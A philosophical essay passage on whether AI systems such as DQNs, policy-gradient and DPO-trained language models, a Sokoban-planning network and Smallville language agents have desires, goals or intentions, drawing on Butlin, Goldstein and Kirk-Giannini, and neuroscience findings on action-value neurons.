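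The deep Q-network, or DQN, outputs action values. In 2015 it learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do. Its input is the picture on the screen and its reward comes from the game score, as the philosopher Patrick Butlin explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). The network outputs an estimated value for each action open to a player, and the program takes the action with the highest estimate. Training corrects the estimates with the same prediction error that the cleaning robot used.

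In his 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asks which states of an AI system could be experiences that feel good or bad, if the system were conscious. On his account, such a state picks out something that is happening or that the system imagines, and motivates a response that treats it as good or bad. Someone who backs away from a rearing cobra, for example, treats the snake as bad. Butlin tentatively adds that such a state feeds into further thinking and doesn't cause action directly. A DQN's outputs don't meet this condition, because the only step left is to pick the largest. He therefore calls them "more like feelings of motivation".

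He contrasts them with the value network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo looks ahead through possible moves, and its value network rates the positions they might lead to. A good rating makes AlphaGo more likely to play the moves that lead there. The ratings therefore describe imagined positions, and the program still has to use them to choose a move.

Butlin's description fits Rehn's view, which identifies action values with the agent's will, not with everything it wants. But the contrast depends as much on the surrounding program as on the values themselves. An engineer could put a DQN inside a program that looks several moves ahead and rates each position it might reach by the highest action value there. The network would be unchanged, but its outputs would now feed further evaluation. The larger program would also act for reasons, in the sense used in *Reinforcement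 learning and artificial agency*, because it would search forward through a model.

### Training that throws the values away

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Training makes an action more likely in similar situations if it turns out better than usual, and less likely if it turns out worse. Many of these methods estimate what is usual by training a second network, called a critic, to predict state values.

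Suppose the cleaning robot is in the corridor, and its policy gives sweeping and driving to the room a 50 per cent chance each. The critic's estimate of the corridor's value is 4.25. The robot drives to the room and finds it open, which is worth 9, or 4.75 more than the estimate. With a softmax policy and a learning rate of 0.1, the chance of driving rises to 62 per cent. If the door had been locked, the result would have been 4.25 below the estimate, and the chance of driving would have fallen to 40 per cent. The critic plays no part in choosing actions, so an engineer can delete it after training without changing the robot's behaviour.

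Engineers often train language models without a critic. In group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a maths problem. Two are correct and earn 1, and the others earn 0, so the average is 0.25. The correct answers are 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. GRPO then divides these differences by the spread of rewards in the group. Training makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the correct answers. The training program, not the model, calculates the average, which is an estimate of a state value.

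This is a problem for the view that desires are action values. If engineers trained a DQN and a policy network on the same game until both made the same move on every screen, that view would imply that the DQN has desires and the policy network has none.

Minds that produce identical behaviour can still differ. If one pupil works out 17 × 6 and another remembers the answer, only the first has multiplied, though both know that the answer is 102. Wanting seems more like knowing than like multiplying, since there are many ways to come to want something.

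Butlin also thinks that systems with the same behaviour can differ in an important way, but he locates the difference in how they were trained. He counts a system as an agent if its outputs result from learning that was sensitive to instrumental value, meaning how an output helps to bring later rewards within reach. The DQN, which has action values, and the policy network, which doesn't, both meet this condition, even after engineers switch learning off. A third network, also without action values, could learn to play identically to both by copying their moves from a list of screens and correct responses. Butlin denies that this network would be an agent, because its training would take no account of what a move leads to.

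If agency depends on training history, an engineer who lost her training records could no longer tell which of her networks were agents. Butlin accepts a similar consequence for people: a perfect replica of a living adult that formed by chance in a swamp wouldn't be an agent at first. It is easier to believe that having a goal depends on history, in the sense in which a heart has a function, than that wanting something now does, since an overtrained rat has the history but not the desire.

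### Looking for action values in the brain

Animal learning strengthens the objection. In 2021 Daniel Bennett, Yael Niv and Angela Langdon proposed "value-free" models of how animals learn from reward, in which animals learn as policy networks do, without action values. Nobody doubts that a hungry rat wants food, so if rats learn this way, their desires can't be action values.

Some evidence favours models that adjust a policy directly over models that learn values. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* reports on mice that learned to collect a reward that came after a signal and a pause. The mice improved by preparing for the reward and by reacting faster when it came. The researchers fitted two models to the behaviour of nine mice. One model learned values and the other adjusted the policy directly, and both had the same number of adjustable parameters. The policy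 model fitted significantly better, which counts against that particular value model, though another value model might do better.

A program can also solve a standard reinforcement learning problem without a value function. The one in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* did so by acting to fulfil expectations it had learned. So we can't infer from successful behaviour alone that an animal has values.

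The most direct evidence for action values in animals comes from recordings in the striatum, a deep brain structure that receives much of the brain's dopamine. Researchers reported that the firing rates of between 12 and 40 per cent of striatal neurons followed the average reward of exactly one of two actions. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that these studies had at least one of two flaws.

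One flaw in a standard test for action-value neurons is that it treats each trial as independent of the last. Action values and firing rates both change gradually, and two gradual changes often seem related when they aren't, like the price of bread and the height of a child. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and had nothing to do with any task. The test classified 42 per cent of them as action-value neurons, when slightly under 10 per cent should have passed by chance. It also detected 42 per cent of simulated neurons that did represent action values.

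The other flaw is that the test can misclassify neurons that represent the policy. Suppose a neuron fires faster the more likely the animal is to go left. Its firing will tend to rise with the value of going left and fall with the value of going right. In a noisy recording, only one of these relations may be strong enough to detect, and the test then classifies the neuron as representing that one value. This can happen even if the animal has never calculated an action value.

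Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein took recordings in which others had found action-value neurons, applied a method that avoids the problem of slow changes, and found none. They concluded only that the claim about the striatum needs new experiments, and left open whether action values occur elsewhere in the brain. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) disagreed with them in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*.

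In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, researchers stimulated dopamine neurons in mice and recorded from 5,109 units in the striatum of eight animals. They concluded that the stimulation was enough to create action-value signals in some of the recorded neurons. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between firing and reward, but the researchers estimated the values with a Q-learning model, so the result depends on how well that model describes the mice.

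The dispute bears on how brains choose, but if Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein turned out to be right, nobody would conclude that mice don't want anything. We are much surer that animals have desires than that they have action values, so it would be rash to treat action values as necessary for desire.

### Values that an observer can work out

A defender of action values can answer that a policy contains them implicitly. Fox and Loewenstein's claim that direct policy learning isn't free of values was of this kind, and for some training methods there is an exact formula. These methods give the agent a bonus for keeping its policy varied, equal to a number β times the entropy of the policy. In a given state, the best policy is the one that maximises

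Σ π(a) × Q(a) + β × H(π)

where π(a) is the probability of action a and H(π) is the entropy that Rehn used to measure freedom, here with natural logarithms. If we shift a little probability from one action to another, the total changes by the difference between the two actions in Q(a) − β log π(a). At the best policy no such shift can help, so this quantity must be the same for every action. Calling it V, we get

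β × log π(a) = Q(a) − V

V is the average action value plus the entropy bonus, so it serves as the state value, and the right-hand side is the advantage. The advantages of an agent trained this way can therefore be inferred from how often it takes each action.

For the cleaning robot with β = 0.5, driving is worth 4.5 and sweeping 4, so the best policy is to drive 73 per cent of the time. An observer who knows β can calculate 0.5 × log(0.73/0.27) and find that driving is worth about 0.5 more than sweeping, but, as with any softmax, she can't recover the values 4.5 and 4.

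Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) applied this to language models in *From r to Q**. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token. The network gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The best policy with an entropy bonus has the same formula, so we can read the logits as action values. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that every language model has the right action values for some reward function, though that function may be very odd.

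They were mainly interested in direct preference optimisation, or DPO. In this method, people choose the better of two answers, and training makes the model favour the chosen answer more than an earlier version of the model did. DPO uses no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. If π₀ is the policy of the earlier version, the result for a fully trained model is

β × log[π(a) / π₀(a)] = r + V(next state) − V(current state)

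With β = 0.1, a token whose probability has doubled scores about 0.07. The right-hand side is the reward after shaping with the potential V. So the observer again learns how much better a token was than the model's average prospects, but can't separate the reward from the shaping.

These scores have practical uses. Rafailov and colleagues found that they give some indication of which parts of an answer deserve credit. The model also produced better answers when a search kept several promising continuations and compared their total probabilities.

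Other researchers have deliberately trained language models to estimate action values. *Q-SFT* (2024) notes that this usually requires adding new output units with untrained weights, and proposes a form of supervised fine-tuning instead. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) compares two ways of teaching a model to find a path between points in a network. Policy-gradient training gives a reward at the end that depends on whether the whole path is valid. Q-learning trains the model's logits to estimate action values, and penalizes each step between points that aren't connected. The policy-gradient model also outputs logits, but they aren't trained to predict reward.

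Implicit rewards may also be poor guides to what a model has learned to favour. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) derives how training on one answer changes the implicit reward of another, and the change depends partly on which tokens the two answers share. A model that has learned to favour an answer may therefore assign too low an implicit reward to a paraphrase of it.

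### Is a recoverable value the agent's own?

The formula applies to too many things to show that a model has desires. It applies even to a bent coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time, and with β = 0.5 it assigns heads a value 0.5 higher than tails. A language model that has learned only to continue railway timetables also has implicit action values, for a reward function that favours correct timetables.

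The size of the recovered values also depends on β, which is part of the training method. If β had been 5, the same 73 per cent would have meant a difference of 5 instead of 0.5. Someone who had only the finished network could therefore work out the order of its preferences and their relative sizes, but not their absolute sizes.

A defender might reply that logits decide what the model writes, just as a DQN's outputs decide what it plays, so a DQN has no better claim to desires. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only explicit action values count. But a policy network, unlike a DQN, doesn't predict reward. If a DQN outputs 4.5 and gets no reward, its prediction was wrong, and further training will correct it. A policy network that gives driving a 73 per cent chance has made no prediction about reward, so it can't be wrong in this way. On an action-based theory this hardly matters,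 because a desire needs to move the agent and doesn't need to predict anything. But that theory also requires the agent to act on its beliefs about how to get what it wants, which distinguishes a desire from a bend in a coin that makes it favour one side.

The implicit values can also be used to compare possible futures, as AlphaGo's ratings are. In the search that Rafailov and colleagues tested, a program adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each continuation and keeps the continuations with the highest totals. We therefore have better reason to attribute the values to the model and the search program together than to a model that samples one token after another.

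### Plans inside a box-pushing network

A network without a model of its surroundings might still plan. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a walled 8-by-8 grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by model-free training and does three rounds of internal calculation before each move.

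The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal activity, whether the player would later step onto each square of the grid and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off that square and which way. The classifiers did far better with the network's activity than with the board alone, so they weren't just working out the moves from the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

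The network seemed to build these routes both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles it first planned a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others it changed which box would go to which target. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps at the start, the arrows became better predictions of what it did afterwards. This extra time began to help the network solve more puzzles at about the stage of training when the classifiers could first read its plans reliably.

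To test whether the plans caused the moves, the researchers altered the plans. They built 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. The player normally takes the short route. The researchers changed the network's activity so that it represented the squares on the short route as ones the player would never use and the first step of the long route as part of the plan. As a control, they changed the activity by similar amounts in random directions. The table shows how often the player solved the puzzle by the long route.

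| Altered plan | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's own route | 95% | 90% | 99% | 28–34% |
| The route of a box | 56% | 73% | 81% | 4–32% |

This is much better evidence of a plan than behaviour alone could give. It also shows that "model-free" describes how engineers built and trained a network, not necessarily how it works. The Sokoban network seems to have learned to predict what its moves would do, so the case for saying it has intentions may not depend on Ashton and Franklin's argument that an agent can have intentions without planning.

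A plan of this kind can show which of two equally good options the network has chosen, just as a robot's stored target shows which of two restaurants it is heading to. Action values can't show this. No designer gave the network a place to store its choice, as one did for the robot.

Whether the plan amounts to an intention in Bratman's sense depends on how settled it is. Bush and colleagues suppressed the short route at every step, so their experiment doesn't show whether the network would have stayed on the long route if they had stopped. Researchers could test this by installing a plan once, where two routes are equally long, and then pushing the player slightly off course. If the player recalculated and took whichever route was now shorter, it would behave like the program in the restaurant experiment.

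*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) argues that Bratman is wrong to put intention before planning. In reinforcement learning, planning means simulating what would follow from possible decisions, so it has to happen during deliberation, before an intention ends it. The agent also chooses ends and means together, because it finds out what an end is worth by simulating the steps that lead to it. The Sokoban network fits this description well, since it settles which box goes to which target while working out the routes. But Bratman could accept all of that as an account of how agents decide. His claim is about what happens afterwards. A woman who has decided to go to the coast looks up trains and stops comparing the trip with staying at home, and simulation doesn't explain why she stops comparing them.

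### Desires in a text file

Language models may contain evaluations that aren't action values. Butlin cites work by Oscar Gilg on evaluative representations in language models, and work by the AI company Anthropic on how its models represent emotion concepts. He reports that evaluative representations influence which tasks a model chooses and how it detects errors. They seem to come less from reinforcement learning than from the model's ability to represent a persona, a character it plays. A novelist can likewise represent a thief's delight in a theft without sharing it, but the model, unlike the novelist, acts on the character's evaluations. Butlin's brief remarks don't settle whether an evaluation that guides the model in one role would also guide it in another.

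In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini look for desires outside the network. They discuss language agents, which consist of a language model and a program that stores observations, goals and plans as ordinary sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town built in 2023. One of its characters had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program prompted the language model with this goal and relevant memories to produce a plan. The character then invited every resident, asked them what they would like to do and used their suggestions.

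The stored sentence that states the goal is the best candidate for the character's desire, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that it qualifies on most theories. It disposes the character to act in ways that would bring the party about if the character's beliefs were true. It makes sense of the character's many conversations, which is enough for philosophers who think that to have a desire is to be interpretable in this way. It also has a meaning and causes behaviour, as theories that treat desires as inner representations require. Only theories that tie desire to conscious pleasure would clearly exclude a system without consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had argued earlier, in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, that such agents are predictable because anyone can read their goals.

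The file contains no estimates of how good any action would be, so no action values are involved. It can therefore include wishes, which a list of action values leaves out. A character could store the sentence "You want your brother to be alive again", and it would stay in the file unchanged even if the language model never found a way to act on it.

But a sentence isn't a desire just because it contains the word "want". If a programmer added a step that reversed each goal before the language model received it, the character's file would still list a party as what the character wants, but the character would go round town persuading people to stay at home. What the character wants depends on how the program uses the sentence, just as the effect of the cleaning robot's table depends on the robot's rule for choosing actions. It also depends on the language model's training. If the model had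 learned to avoid helping with something in the file, the character might not pursue the stated goal.

Butlin has raised a different objection. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides on the debate, he agreed in 2024 that the Smallville characters are agents that represent their goals, but denied that representing a goal is enough for desire. His example, from the philosopher Warren Quinn, is a man in a strange state that makes him turn on every radio he sees. The man sees nothing good about radios being on, and his urge is unconnected to anything else he cares about. He seems to have no reason to turn them on.

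Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, discussing the same example, suggest that an agent may be attracted to an action, and not merely disposed to perform it, if the disposition comes from reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals. The character who invites her neighbours because she is planning a party would pass this test, unlike someone acting from habit. This explains why she is attracted to sending invitations, but not why she is attracted to the party, which is one of the goals she started with. The man with the radios could also pass the test by reasoning about how to reach a radio on a high shelf.

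Butlin requires more of an agent than goals and reasoning. First, the process that selects its actions must have the function of serving its goals, and it is unclear whether a language model acquires this function when it learns to predict text. Second, the agent must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. People, for example, drop some desires after repeated frustration and come to want new things through what they do. The Smallville characters fail this second condition because their designers fixed their goals and the characters reflect only on their memories.

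Requiring coherence would rule out the man's urge, but it may also rule out real desires. A newborn wants milk before it has revised any of its desires, and someone who has tried and failed to reconcile a lifelong craving with her other aims still has the craving. Coherence seems more relevant to whether an agent has good reason to pursue what it wants than to whether it wants it.
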